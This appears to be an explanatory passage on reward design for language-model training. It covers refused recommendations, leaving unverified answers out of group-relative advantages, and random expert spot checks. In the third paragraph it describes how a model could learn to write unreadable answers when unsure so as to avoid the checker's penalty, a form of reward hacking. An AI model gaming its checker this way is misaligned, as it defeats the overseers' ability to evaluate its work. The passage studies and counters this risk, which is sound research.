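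A developer should not automatically score a recommendation as zero in training because someone refused to act on it. If the doctors refuse a hundred recommendations that each have a 90% chance of being right, and the developer records every refusal as a failure, training will penalise about 90 correct answers. The harm of 20 is a good reason to keep the drugs from the patient, but it does not make the advice more likely to be wrong. MONA is designed to lose some correct answers this way in exchange for protection against some kinds of cheating.

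A developer can avoid rewarding or penalising an unverified answer by leaving it out of the advantage calculation. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question, and the checker confirms that four are right and two are wrong but cannot classify the other two. If those two are scored as zeros, group-relative training gives them an advantage of −1, the same as the known mistakes. If the developer leaves them out, the average reward of the remaining six is 0.67. The right answers then get an advantage of about +0.71, the wrong ones get about −1.41, and the two unverified ones are neither rewarded nor penalised directly.

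This is still not entirely neutral. Making the recognised answers more probable leaves less probability for everything else, so repeated training can gradually eliminate good answers that nobody checks. Training could also have the opposite effect. An answer that the checker cannot read now scores higher than one it marks wrong, so a model could learn to write unreadable answers when it is unsure.

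Random expert checks reduce both problems. If the developer sends a random tenth of the unrecognised answers to an expert and gives each verdict ten times the weight, the average signal is the same as if the expert had checked them all, though noisier. Good unfamiliar answers then earn a reward on average, and unreadable wrong ones earn a penalty, provided the expert can tell them apart.
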